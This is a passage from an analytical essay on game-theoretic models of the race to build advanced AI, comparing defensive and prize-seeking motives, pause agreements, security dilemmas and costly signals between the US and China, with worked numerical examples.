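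The post also works through a case in which a careful player who cares only about avoiding disaster faces a reckless rival. A reader corrected the algebra, and in the corrected version the careful player should start cutting corners only if its chance of winning is below one in four, however reckless the rival is.

### What the 2013 model leaves out

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once and cannot change it when it sees what the others are doing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) therefore class the model as static. Their *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets two firms speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Armstrong and colleagues' model also has no option for everyone to stop, whereas Roussel and colleagues replace its sliding scale of safety with a choice between racing and pausing.

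The teams also have the same enmity and the same range of possible capabilities, and none knows whether it is ahead. If they knew, the leader's level of safety would depend on the size of its lead.

A less obvious simplification is that complete safety can always be achieved by giving up one point of score. If nobody yet knows how to make a system safe, even the two prize-seekers in the first row of the table would run some risk. Their 0 percent means only that they have no reason to reduce safety.

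The exact percentages are therefore not forecasts. The difference between the motives is more reliable, because it depends on little more than the fact that a disaster destroys the prize. That difference would disappear if racers ignored the possibility of disaster, since only W + L would then matter.

### Patenting to keep a rival out

Economists studied defensive racing long before anyone modelled an AI race. In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery asked whether a monopolist would spend more than a newcomer to patent a new technology. Gilbert (2006) explains their argument in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation.

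Suppose the monopolist earns 100. If a newcomer gets the patent, the two will compete, leaving the monopolist with 40 and the newcomer with 30. The newcomer would pay up to 30 for the patent, but the monopolist would pay up to 60 to keep its monopoly. It would pay this even if the new technology were no better than its old one, in which case it might never use the patent. Economists call such unused patents "sleeping patents" (Norbäck et al., 2020).

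The monopolist is a pure defender, with nothing to gain (W = 0) and 60 to lose (L = 60), while the newcomer is a pure prize-seeker, with 30 to gain (W = 30). The monopolist wins because competition shrinks total profit from 100 to 70, so it has more to lose than the newcomer has to gain.

This result needs strong assumptions. The highest spender must be nearly certain to get the patent, the patent must exclude everyone else, and there must be no other way into the market. The newcomer must also be unable to sell the patent if it wins. Salant (1982), in a comment on Gilbert and Newbery's article, showed that if firms can trade patents, the more efficient developer always wins the race and pre-emptive patenting does not occur.

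Reinganum (1984) replied to Gilbert and Newbery in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, dropping the assumption that spending more guarantees success. In her model, the monopolist invests less than the challenger and usually loses the patent. Gilbert explains that an innovating monopolist replaces profits it already had, so it gains less than a challenger starting from nothing. As long as the challenger seems unlikely to succeed, the monopolist has little reason to hurry.

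Reinganum's result is strongest for inventions that make the old technology irrelevant, which AGI might well do. If the old technology remains a close substitute, the monopolist can again have reason to pre-empt a rival. Gilbert found plausible examples in which the monopolist invests more than twice as fast as a potential entrant.

A defender's effort therefore depends on how threatening its rival looks. *Strategic R&D Policy* (Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph, 1989), which covers races between firms or countries, similarly separates the "profit incentive" from the "competitive threat". Doraszelski (2008) explains that the profit incentive is how hard a firm works when its rival does nothing, and the competitive threat is how hard it works when its rival's effort is unlimited. In the terms used here, a racer gains W by succeeding if its rival does nothing, and W + L by getting there first if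 its rival is about to win. A pure defender would do nothing in the first case and might race as hard as it can in the second.

### Having the technology without using it

The sleeping patent suggests a safer way to race defensively. A defender wants to stop its rival from dominating, so perhaps it could build AGI first and leave it switched off until it was safe to use. This is impossible in the 2013 model, because the winner's AI immediately either works or causes a disaster.

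The comparison with patents fails because an unused patent still stops others from using the invention, whereas an unused AGI does not stop anyone from building another. If the defender's rival finishes a few months later and deploys its AGI, the defender has gained only those months. The defender could use its own AGI to stop the rival, but that would mean deploying it.

An AGI held in reserve could still help if it deterred the rival, or if the defender could switch it on quickly enough to avoid being dominated. The defender would then need to stay roughly level with its rival, and could use any lead to work on safety. How well this would work depends on how quickly a rival could turn deployed AI into a decisive lead.

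Training AI models without using them would also remove only part of the danger. Gan separates the danger of using a model from the danger of training a stronger one with unknown properties, and assumes that each contributes half of the hazard in the 18-month race. If labs trained the same models at the same speed but never used them, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 50 percent.

Fudenberg and Koh consider firms whose new capabilities stay hidden and harmless until deployment. The longer the delay before deployment, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival can respond, and the harder it is for the two to keep to a slower pace. A defender that quietly holds back a powerful system may reduce the risk of an accident, but a rival that suspects the system exists may decide to hurry.

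## Would a defensive racer stop if its rival stopped?

A pure defender would stop if it were sure enough that its rival had stopped. It races only to avoid the loss L, and a rival that has really stopped cannot inflict that loss. How sure the defender must be depends on how much it fears losing and how dangerous it thinks AI is. A racer with a large enough prize motive would keep racing, because the prize is easier to win when nobody else is trying.

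### The choice between building and pausing

Suppose two sides each decide whether to build AGI or pause, without seeing the other's choice. If both pause, nothing changes. If one builds alone, it gains a decisive lead unless there is a disaster. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. Suppose also, for now, that the probability of disaster is r whether one side builds or both do.

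The game is close to one in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which mostly assumes that winning is exactly as good as losing is bad. Here W and L can differ. Each side may also be unsure whether its rival will build, and b is the probability it assigns to that.

| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −(1−r)L − rD |
| Build | (1−r)W − rD | (1−r)(W−L)/2 − rD |

Subtracting the top row from the bottom row gives the gain from building rather than pausing. This is (1−r)W − rD if the rival pauses and (1−r)(W+L)/2 if the rival builds. Weighting the two by their probabilities gives

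gain from building = (1−b)[(1−r)W − rD] + b(1−r)(W+L)/2

L matters only if the rival builds, so the temptation to break a mutual pause depends on W and not on L. Fear only lowers the level of suspicion at which a side starts building.

The table below uses D = 100 and r = 10 percent.

| W | L | Gain if rival pauses | Gain if rival builds | Builds once b passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | −10 | 22.5 | 31% |
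| 0 | 100 | −10 | 45 | 18% |
| 5 | 50 | −5.5 | 24.75 | 18% |
| 20 | 0 | 8 | 9 | Always builds |

Doubling the first defender's fear from 50 to 100 lowers its threshold from 31 to 18 percent, and so does giving it a prize of only 5. The racer with W = 20 builds even if it is certain its rival has stopped, as would any racer with W above about 11, which is rD/(1−r).

Fear does affect whether a side wants a mutual pause. A racer with W = 30 and L = 0 expects to gain 3.5 from a race that both sides join, so it would rather race than have both pause. If L is also 30, it expects to lose 10 from the same race and would prefer the pause. But it would still gain 17 by breaking the pause, so fear gives it no reason to keep an agreement.

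*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the same dividing line in terms of risk. A mutual pause is an equilibrium once the risk of disaster, r, exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from disaster. If disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent risk is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent is enough. For a pure defender, W is zero, so any risk above zero is enough. The essay replies to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that restraint would need a risk "well north of 50%". That is true only if winning is at least as good as disaster is bad.

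But another motive can lead a racer to break a pause. One of the essay's readers pointed out that building superintelligence quickly might determine whether an individual decision-maker dies of old age or lives almost indefinitely. This benefit is not part of W, because the decision-maker would get it whoever built the AI, but a pause would delay it. If a pure defender valued avoiding the delay at 20, it would gain 8 by building while its rival paused, just like the racer with W = 20. The author replied that most government officials weren't thinking about life extension, though the heads of AI companies might be.

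### If a second builder makes disaster more likely

So far, r has been the same for one builder as for two. But a race encourages both sides to cut corners, and the loser's AI might also cause a disaster. Suppose r is 10 percent if one side builds and 30 percent if both do. The gain from joining a rival that is certain to build is then

0.35W + 0.55L − 20

The 20 is the extra expected loss from disaster. A defender with L = 20 now stays out even if it is certain that its rival is building, because joining would leave it 9 worse off. A defender with L = 50 still races, but only if b is above 57 percent, up from 31 percent. If the rival is certain to build, a defender races only if its L is above about 36.

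The racer with W = 20 and L = 0 also becomes more responsive, but in the opposite direction, building if its rival pauses and staying out if its rival builds. Two such racers are playing chicken, the game in which each driver wants to go straight only if the other swerves. Each has a reason to convince the other that it will never stop, whereas two defenders would want to convince each other that they had already stopped.

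### Stopping is different from slowing down

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, models two countries that can develop AGI at a baseline pace or an accelerated one. Neither can stop, and exactly one of them is certain to get there first. The winner receives A and the loser B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

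Accelerating improves a country's expected reward by (0.5 − x)(A − B), whatever its rival does. It adds the cost c only if the rival is keeping to the baseline, since otherwise both countries are paying c already. This gives two cases:

- If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate.
- If it is less than c, they are in a stag hunt, so mutual restraint is also an equilibrium.

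A − B is the whole difference between winning and losing, W + L, so in this model fear does tempt a country to break an agreement. For the defender with L = 50, suppose c is 10, the expected loss from a 10 percent risk of disaster. If x is 25 percent, accelerating against a slow rival gains the defender 12.5 and adds an expected loss of 10, so it accelerates. The same defender would have kept to a mutual pause, but it breaks a mutual slowdown because a slow rival can still win.

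This is a problem for pacing, which slows AI development without stopping it. A defender might honour a pacing agreement only if the agreement also kept its rival from gaining a decisive lead.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, the countries earn smaller returns from ordinary AI. Suppose each country picks one pace and sticks to it. In the example above, the defender would gain 2.5 by accelerating. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, the defender has no reason to accelerate as long as it earns at least about 0.3 more per round at the baseline pace. If the chance is 50 percent, it must earn at least 2.5 more. Restraint should therefore be hardest to keep up when AGI seems close, although Abraham and colleagues hold the chance constant throughout a race.

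Countries can also threaten to accelerate permanently if their rival ever accelerates. Game theorists usually expect such threats to make cooperation easier in repeated games. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also a RAND paper, starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Repeating this game instead makes the competition worse, as do pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs. Cooperation can become possible only when the model includes risks that build up for both countries, such as misuse and misalignment. In both RAND papers, restraint thus depends on shared danger.

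### How sure must a defender be?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) goes furthest in arguing that a defender should hold back. Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states mainly want to survive. They argue that the race is then a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt.

They admit that a defender could still build. In their example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence. It considers that just as bad as losing control of its own, because China would either lose control or dominate. So the United States builds, preferring a 10 percent chance of catastrophe to a 20 percent one. But if it became confident that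 the chance of China building was below 10 percent, it would do better to hold back.

How much trust a stag hunt requires depends heavily on the payoffs. In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative table, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing 1, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0. A state with these payoffs should race only if it thinks its rival is at least 89 percent likely to race. For the defender with L = 100 in the earlier table, the threshold is 18 percent. The thresholds differ because the first state loses 8 if it races while its rival holds back, and only 1 if it holds back while its rival races. The defender's corresponding losses are 10 and 45. Knowing that a race is a stag hunt is therefore of little use in predicting whether a state would stop without estimates of these losses.

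Katzke and Futerman give reasons to think that racing harms even the winner. An AI that could overwhelm every army would probably have to improve very quickly, leaving little time to learn how to control it. Anyone who thinks L is large because they expect such an AI should therefore think r is large too. They also argue that whoever controlled such an AI could dominate their own country, so an American victory might end American democracy, and W could be negative. With W = −20, the defender with L = 50 would wait until it was 67 percent sure that its rival was building, instead of 31 percent.

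Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise try to weaken the case for racing by changing the payoffs. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, they first lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the added risk of catastrophe. This makes restraint more attractive, but racing is still each side's best choice, since a side that holds back alone still gets 0. They then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because even a winner might not gain a decisive lead. A side whose rival holds back now gets 3 whether it races or not, so racing is no longer always the better choice. But if the payoff for racing alone were even slightly above 3, racing would again be better whatever the rival did.

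Their better argument is that b is not fixed, because a country that races may convince its rival that it must race too. Suppose r is back at 10 percent throughout, and the rival is certain to build if the defender with L = 50 builds. The defender should then build only if it thinks the rival would be at least 59 percent likely to build even if the defender did not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens, a case they consider unrealistic. Writing with Matthew Rendall in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* in October 2026, they still judged that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and urged the United States not to provoke it.

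### When the rival is already racing

Tan studies the case that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set aside, which is b = 1 in the build-or-pause formula. The term containing D is then multiplied by zero, so the size of the disaster does not affect the decision. Tan points out that this is why the "suicide region" paper and the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues disagree. Countries in the RAND model can still avoid a race, whereas Tan's players are already in one.

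To illustrate the suicide region, suppose deploying AGI costs 10, it works safely 80 percent of the time, D is 100, and the second player gets nothing.

- If AGI is worth more than 12.5 to a player, deploying first is better than letting the rival deploy.
- If it is worth less than 37.5, the player should expect to lose by deploying.

When the value of AGI is between these two limits, players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If AGI is worth 30, deploying leaves a player 6 worse off on average, but waiting for the rival to deploy leaves it 20 worse off. If D doubles to 200, the lower limit stays at 12.5 and the upper limit rises to 62.5.

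Tan writes that the loser of the race would lose its sovereignty. In the equations, though, the loser only misses the prize, so the players race only to win it. If losing also reduced their payoff by 12.5 or more, they would deploy even an AGI that was worth nothing to them, but only because the rival was about to deploy. If the rival had really stopped, they would lose nothing by waiting, and deploying such an AGI would be pointless and dangerous.

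The disaster cancels out only if it is equally likely whoever deploys. If a second builder makes disaster more likely, as in the 30 percent example, D again counts against racing. But D counts in favour of racing when a player thinks it is safer than its rival, as it did for the developer with a careless rival. Tan calls this incentive the "saviour premium". It grows in proportion to D, so those most worried about disaster have the most reason to hurry if they trust themselves more than their rivals. Like L, the premium disappears if the rival stops.

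Tan proposes making whoever deploys an unsafe AGI liable for the damage. Only that player would bear the liability, so it would not cancel out as the disaster does.

### Racing at an expected loss

A racer can feel trapped even without fearing domination. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms hoping to win the prize will race at an expected loss if the number of such firms exceeds a critical level. Wioletta Dziuda, a co-author of the model, told UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

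Something similar happens in the build-or-pause game when W = 15, L = 0 and r = 10 percent. A lone builder expects to gain 3.5, while two builders expect to lose 3.25 each. Neither quits, because it would expect to lose 10 if the other built alone. A company in this position could truthfully complain that it was losing by racing and would lose more by dropping out, but it would still build if its rival stopped.

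Prize-seekers can also respond to a rival's restraint. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if one firm credibly commits to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. A company that slows down when its rival does is therefore not necessarily a defender, and a more demanding test is whether it would stop altogether if its rival stopped.

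### Own gain and harm from a rival

Fudenberg and Koh separate two similar motives in their model of two firms that can change speed at any time. If a firm's own capability is A and its rival's is A′, it earns profit at the rate

exp(αA − βA′)

α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β measures how much it suffers from its rival's, so they play much the same roles as W and L respectively.

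Safety research advances at a steady speed g, a fraction of the maximum speed of AI development. Disaster becomes possible only when the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the firms pace, they advance together with safety research and run no risk, but if they race, they keep getting further ahead of it.

Which of these the firms do depends on the hazard of racing, meaning the risk of disaster per unit of time. The table shows the results for firms that respond only to the current state of the race, assuming g = 0.5 and a constant hazard whenever AI is ahead of safety.

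| Outcome | Hazard | α = 2, β = 1 | α = 2, β = 1.5 | α = 3, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing only | Below (1−g)(α−β) | Below 0.5 | Below 0.25 | Below 1 |
| Racing or pacing | Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | 0.25 to 1 | 1 to 1.5 |
| Pacing only | Above (1−g)α | Above 1 | Above 1 | Above 1.5 |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth the firms get if both race. If the hazard is below this cutoff, racing is worth the danger even for two firms that could trust each other completely. A larger β lowers the cutoff because each firm's progress takes away more of the other's gains.

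The upper cutoff is the growth a firm gives up if it slows down while its rival keeps racing. It does not depend on β, since the rival's progress does the same harm whether or not the firm slows down. A larger β therefore makes pacing possible at lower levels of danger without making racing any less stable, which widens the middle region where the firms may race or pace. A larger α raises both cutoffs, so the danger must be greater before the firms will pace, and greater still before they will stop racing against a rival that never slows down.

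This agrees with the build-or-pause game, in which fear made a mutual pause more valuable but could not guarantee it. The match is inexact because Fudenberg and Koh require α to be larger than β, which excludes pure defenders. If the hazard grows as AI gets further ahead of safety, α and β also change how heavily the firms weigh later dangers, and their effects are less simple.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example from the middle region, with α = 2, β = 1 and a hazard equivalent to 0.9, in which one firm has a small lead. If both firms are willing to pace, the leader keeps to the safe speed until its rival catches up, and then they advance safely together. If the rival will never stop racing, the leader earns about 1.5 percent less by slowing down until it is caught than by racing from the start. The loss is small, but a firm that only maximises profit would still race.

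Above the upper cutoff, the leader does better by slowing down, even against a rival that always races. The leader's AI determines the danger, so holding back makes the leader safer until the rival catches up. Tan's players can't gain safety this way, because holding back only lets the rival deploy first.

### Progress that a rival cannot see

The results in the table assume that each firm can see the other's capability immediately. When new models stay hidden until deployment, a firm can build a lead before its rival finds out and starts racing too. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had a similar worry about arms control and wrote that "breakout" is too easy.

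If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, the firms race no matter how short the delay before deployment is. If it is above the upper cutoff, they can keep pacing no matter how long the delay is. Between the cutoffs, if the hazard is constant, they can keep pacing only if the delay is shorter than some maximum. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium at every delay and hazard level. Fudenberg and Koh use a weaker test of equilibrium for these results.

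In their formula for the maximum delay, the two motives have opposite effects. With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, a constant hazard of 0.9 and their discount rate of 3, raising β to 1.5 lengthens the maximum delay by about 12 percent, because the race that follows discovery would hurt the cheating firm more. Raising α from 2 to only 2.2 shortens it by about 40 percent. So in this example, firms that mainly fear each other's progress can tolerate slightly more secrecy, while firms that gain more from their own progress need to find out much sooner what their rivals are doing.

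## Can a rival tell a defensive racer from an ambitious one?

Two defenders who knew each other's motives could both stop racing. But neither can tell the other's motive from its chips and models, so they can end up in a race that neither wants.

### Why defence can look like attack

Jervis illustrates the security dilemma with the British navy. Britain needed a fleet that could keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid another country's coast and cut it off from its colonies. The fleet therefore made Britain's neighbours less safe whether or not Britain meant them harm. He argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack has the advantage over defence and whether defensive preparations look different from offensive ones.

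Attack has the advantage in cost when a country must spend more than a dollar to offset each dollar of arms its rival adds. If both countries need $1.20, each response is larger than the last, and spending keeps growing. If both need only 50 cents, each response is half the size of the last, so one extra dollar leads to two dollars of spending in all. Attack can also have the advantage in timing, if whoever strikes first is likely to win. Then even a peaceful country can't safely wait for clear evidence that its rival is arming.

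It is unclear whether AI makes attack or defence cheaper. A model that finds software flaws helps attackers break in and owners make repairs, so much depends on how quickly the owners act. The incentive to move first is more worrying, because anyone who expects a decisive lead already believes that being first matters enormously. That belief is dangerous even if it is wrong, as it was in 1914, when European leaders expected a quick victory for whoever attacked first. Bauschard cites FP Analytics' warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

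When defensive preparations look different from offensive ones, as forts do, defenders can recognise each other and get early warning of an attack. Rivals can't see whether a frontier model is meant for defence or attack. One country might use its model to repair its power grid's software while another builds autonomous drones, but a rival that fears a decisive lead worries about the model itself, because its owner could turn it to a new purpose without building anything the rival would notice. If attack also has the advantage, defenders are in the worst position Jervis describes.

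Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited, which corresponds to L, drives the security dilemma most strongly. A country that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. When Americans argued about whether to rush to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain".

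### Can fear feed on itself?

Schelling (1980), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, imagines a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he expects the burglar to think so. The essay dates from 1958, when people feared a surprise nuclear attack.

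A small fear on each side seems likely to grow by stages into a large one. Schelling tests this with a game in which two players each get 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 0.5 and its victim gets −0.5. Each player also has a known chance of attacking by accident or out of madness, even after deciding not to.

Suppose that chance is 20 percent. A player who holds back then has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, while one who attacks expects only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Each knows that a 20 percent risk is too small to make the other attack out of fear, so neither has any further reason to be afraid. Above 50 percent, attacking has the higher expected payoff, and both attack at once. Fear between rational players who know the odds therefore has no effect below that threshold and makes war certain above it.

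Fear grows by stages if people shoot from nervousness, because each sees that the other is nervous and becomes more nervous. Schelling shows that it can also grow between calm governments with imperfect warning systems. A government that becomes more afraid of attack will act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to mistake a seagull for a bomber and retaliate. Its rival then has more to fear and will also act on weaker evidence.

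Governments in an AI race may have a similar problem, because they have to infer a rival's progress from chip orders, hiring and leaks. A government that fears its rival will gain a decisive lead might start a crash programme because of a rumour, and the rival would then have good evidence of that programme.

Schelling concludes that a player can gain by visibly weakening its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or even by paying for its enemy's alarm system. He compares the players to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

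### How a 5 percent worry can start a race

Schelling assumes that the players know each other's payoffs. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) drops that assumption, and fear then spreads in stages even among calm, rational players.

In their model, two sides each decide whether to build a new weapon. If neither does, both get 0. A side that holds back while its rival builds loses d. A side that builds loses c, but also gains µ if its rival holds back. Each side knows its own c but not its rival's. In an AI race, d would be close to L and µ close to W, while c would include the expected loss from disaster, which the two sides might estimate very differently.

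A side whose cost is below µ builds whatever its rival does. For any other side, the best result is that nobody builds. Suppose d = 100, µ = 4 and every cost between 0 and 80 is equally likely, so that only 5 percent of sides always build. A side that thinks its rival will build with probability p should build if

c < 4(1 − p) + 100p

Since 5 percent of sides always build, p is at least 5 percent. That is enough for every side with a cost below 8.8 to build, and 11 percent of sides have costs that low. So p is at least 11 percent, which leads more sides to build, and so on.

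| Chance that the rival builds | A side builds if its cost is below | Share of sides that build |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 5% |
| 5% | 8.8 | 11% |
| 11% | 14.6 | 18% |
| 18% | 21.5 | 27% |
| 27% | 29.8 | 37% |
| 37% | 39.7 | 50% |
| 50% | 51.7 | 65% |
| 65% | 66.0 | 82% |
| 82% | 83.2 | 100% |

Every side ends up building, although 95 percent would have preferred that nobody did. They reach that decision through reasoning alone, before either side has done anything threatening.

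The chain reaction reaches every side if F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the share of sides with a cost of c or less. It needs enough sides with low to middling costs to keep going. If 5 percent of sides had costs below 4 and all the others had costs above 40, it would stop immediately, because a 5 percent risk justifies building only at a cost below 8.8. Both sides might still build, but only if each was fairly sure that the other would.

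The chain reaction also requires each side to be unsure about the other. If everyone could see that one side's cost was above 8.8, there would be an equilibrium in which that side held back and its rival did too, unless the rival was one of the 5 percent. So it can be enough for one racer to make its motives clear to prevent the chain reaction.

Fear spreads in this way only if one side's toughness makes the other side tougher. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that this happens when conflict does little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, toughness tends to make the other side back down. A race for a decisive lead gives the first mover a large advantage, but one side might back down if both thought disaster likely.

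### When talk can help

Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which talking works, although even the most aggressive side wants its rival to hold back and so has a reason to claim to be peaceful. Each side announces "Hawk" or "Dove" before it decides whether to build. With the numbers used above, the sides could behave as follows.

| Cost of building | Share of sides | Announces | Then |
|---|---|---|---|
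| Below 15 | 19% | Dove | Builds |
| 15 to 29 | 17% | Hawk | Builds unless the rival also announced Hawk |
| Above 29 | 64% | Dove | Builds only if the rival announced Hawk |

The sides in the middle row care most about matching their rival. Announcing Hawk gets them into more races, but they always know what the rival will do. It also identifies them, which leaves a gap in the range of costs among the sides that announce Dove, and that gap stops the chain reaction.

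In this example both sides hold back about 44 percent of the time, whereas without talk they never do. If sides that always build are rare enough, that share approaches 100 percent. But a sincere Dove meets a false one 19 percent of the time and loses 100.

Conciliatory language is poor evidence of a defensive motive, because the most peaceful and the most aggressive sides both use it. A side that openly threatens to race may be easier to make a deal with than one that talks about cooperation.

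### Signals that a prize-seeker would not send

Actions can reveal more than words if they are worse for an ambitious side than for a defensive one. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) shows that such costly signals can work when trustworthy players will risk more to cooperate than untrustworthy ones. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) explains Kydd's model with the payoffs below.

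| | Both hold back | Only this side races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Prize-seeker | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

Being exploited is equally bad for a defensive racer and an ambitious one, but only the ambitious one would rather exploit its rival than cooperate. The rivals play two rounds, so each can use the first to judge whether to trust the other in the second.

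Suppose each side thinks its rival has a one in three chance of being a defender, and both rounds matter equally. Defenders hold back in the first round, and hold back again only if both sides did so. A defender then expects 0 from the first round and 0.67 from the second. If it raced at once, it would get 0.33 and lose the chance to cooperate. A prize-seeker that imitated a defender would lose 0.33 in the first round and gain 0.67 by exploiting a trusting rival in the second, for a total of 0.33. It would get 0.67 by racing at once, so it has no reason to pretend.

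Restraint in the first round is a credible signal only if that round's stakes are neither too low nor too high. If the first round is worth half as much as the second, a prize-seeker gets 0.5 by pretending to be a defender and only 0.33 by racing at once, so restraint doesn't show that a player is defensive. If it is worth more than twice as much, restraint is too risky for a defender. Sceptics call this a "Goldilocks problem" and doubt that the conditions for a credible signal often arise. Kydd replies that a suitable size always exists, however little the players trust each other.

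The right size for the first round may be very hard to find, though. If being exploited means a loss of 9 instead of 1, as it might for sides that fear domination, the first round must be worth between 10.5 and 11.8 percent as much as the second. Nobody could measure the stakes of an AI agreement that precisely.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, mostly students, who played for money. When the first round was worth a fifth as much as the second, defenders sent less than 60 percent of the cooperative signals. When it was worth twice as much as the second, they sent nearly 85 percent. Costlier signals were more reliable, as Kydd predicted. But when players knew that each rival had only a one in three chance of being a defender, pairs of defenders failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 percent of the time, even with intermediate stakes.

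States can signal peaceful intentions by cutting military spending, buying mainly defensive weapons or joining institutions that restrict them. To send a similar signal, an AI developer would have to give up some chance of dominating. Routine safety tests don't signal this, because an ambitious company can pass them and carry on racing. Anthropic's six-week delay is more informative to OpenAI, which could use the time to get ahead, but less so to Beijing, because the United States keeps most of its lead if other American companies carry on.

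### What if the rival really is greedy?

A greedy rival can exploit reassurance. According to Yoder and Haynes, the political scientist Randall Schweller argued in 1996 that states with a full understanding of each other's intentions would compete only if they were hostile and had incompatible goals. He objected that theories of the security dilemma paid too little attention to states that want more than safety. Such a state is willing to sign an agreement that makes others relax, as Hitler's government did when it accepted limits on its navy in 1935.

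Glaser accepts that greedy states exist, but argues that a state often can't tell whether its rival is greedy or insecure, and that a tough policy makes an insecure rival more dangerous. Trying to cooperate may therefore be less risky than guaranteeing a spiral of hostility with a state that might have been peaceful.

The strength of this reply depends on L. In a single round with the payoffs above, a defender should hold back if it is at least 50 percent sure that its rival is a defender who will hold back too. If the loss from being exploited is 9, it must be 90 percent sure. Someone who expects AI to bring a decisive lead therefore has good reason to share Schweller's caution, at least about concessions large enough for a rival to exploit decisively.

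### How Chinese state media read the call to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei called for AI development to slow down, but only as far as America's lead over China allowed. He also wanted continued controls on chip exports and stronger measures against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. These proposals could come from someone who feared Chinese domination or from someone who wanted America to dominate.

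Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, quoted experts who thought that Amodei's proposal and American officials' opposition to a moratorium were both meant to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would actually slow down, because each wanted the others to slow down while it kept going. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, said that the United States always assumes other countries "will do to them what they would do to others". Zhou was talking only about Americans, but the remark also describes how one defender can misjudge another.

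Two days later, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) compared Anthropic's words with its conduct. The company had agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's computing services over ten years, $45 billion with Nscale and $35 billion with Lambda. The article argued that a company that truly believed in slowing down would act on that belief.

Looking at costly actions is the right approach, but these contracts are weak evidence. Anthropic needs computing power to serve its customers and to train new models, and a company can buy capacity for the next decade while slowing down this year. Contrary to Ma's prediction, Anthropic has since delayed its next main training run, although six weeks might not be enough to change his mind.

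The articles show that the proposal was easy to present as containment. They are poor evidence of what China's leaders privately think, because a party newspaper has reason to attack American export controls whatever officials believe about Amodei's sincerity. Its English edition is also written for foreigners, and some of the suspicion it expressed came from Americans, including David Sacks. In the remarks Global Times quoted, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was more restrained. He criticised fear-mongering and confrontation but did not accuse Amodei of a hidden motive.

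Even a Chinese official who wanted to understand American motives would hear conflicting accounts. In Chivvis and Kahl's *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, says Washington agrees on competing with China but not on how the competition should end. Some want to contain China until its government collapses, which Kahl thinks is infeasible and probably reckless. He would rather the United States protect its own security, prosperity and way of life. That aim is defensive but very broad, and Jervis warned that countries that define their security so broadly will almost surely clash with others that do the same.

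An American offer to relax chip controls in return for a verified Chinese slowdown would be a stronger signal of defensive motives than anything Amodei proposed, because a country determined to dominate China would be reluctant to make it. But someone who fears Chinese domination as much as Amodei does would probably consider the offer too dangerous.

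## Do people in experiments take risks from fear or from ambition?

Governments can hide their motives, but experimenters can control what each player stands to gain or lose. In such experiments, many people attack out of fear alone, even when they would gain nothing by winning. It is less certain that fear is stronger than ambition, because few experiments include both motives and vary them separately.

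### Changing fear and greed one at a time

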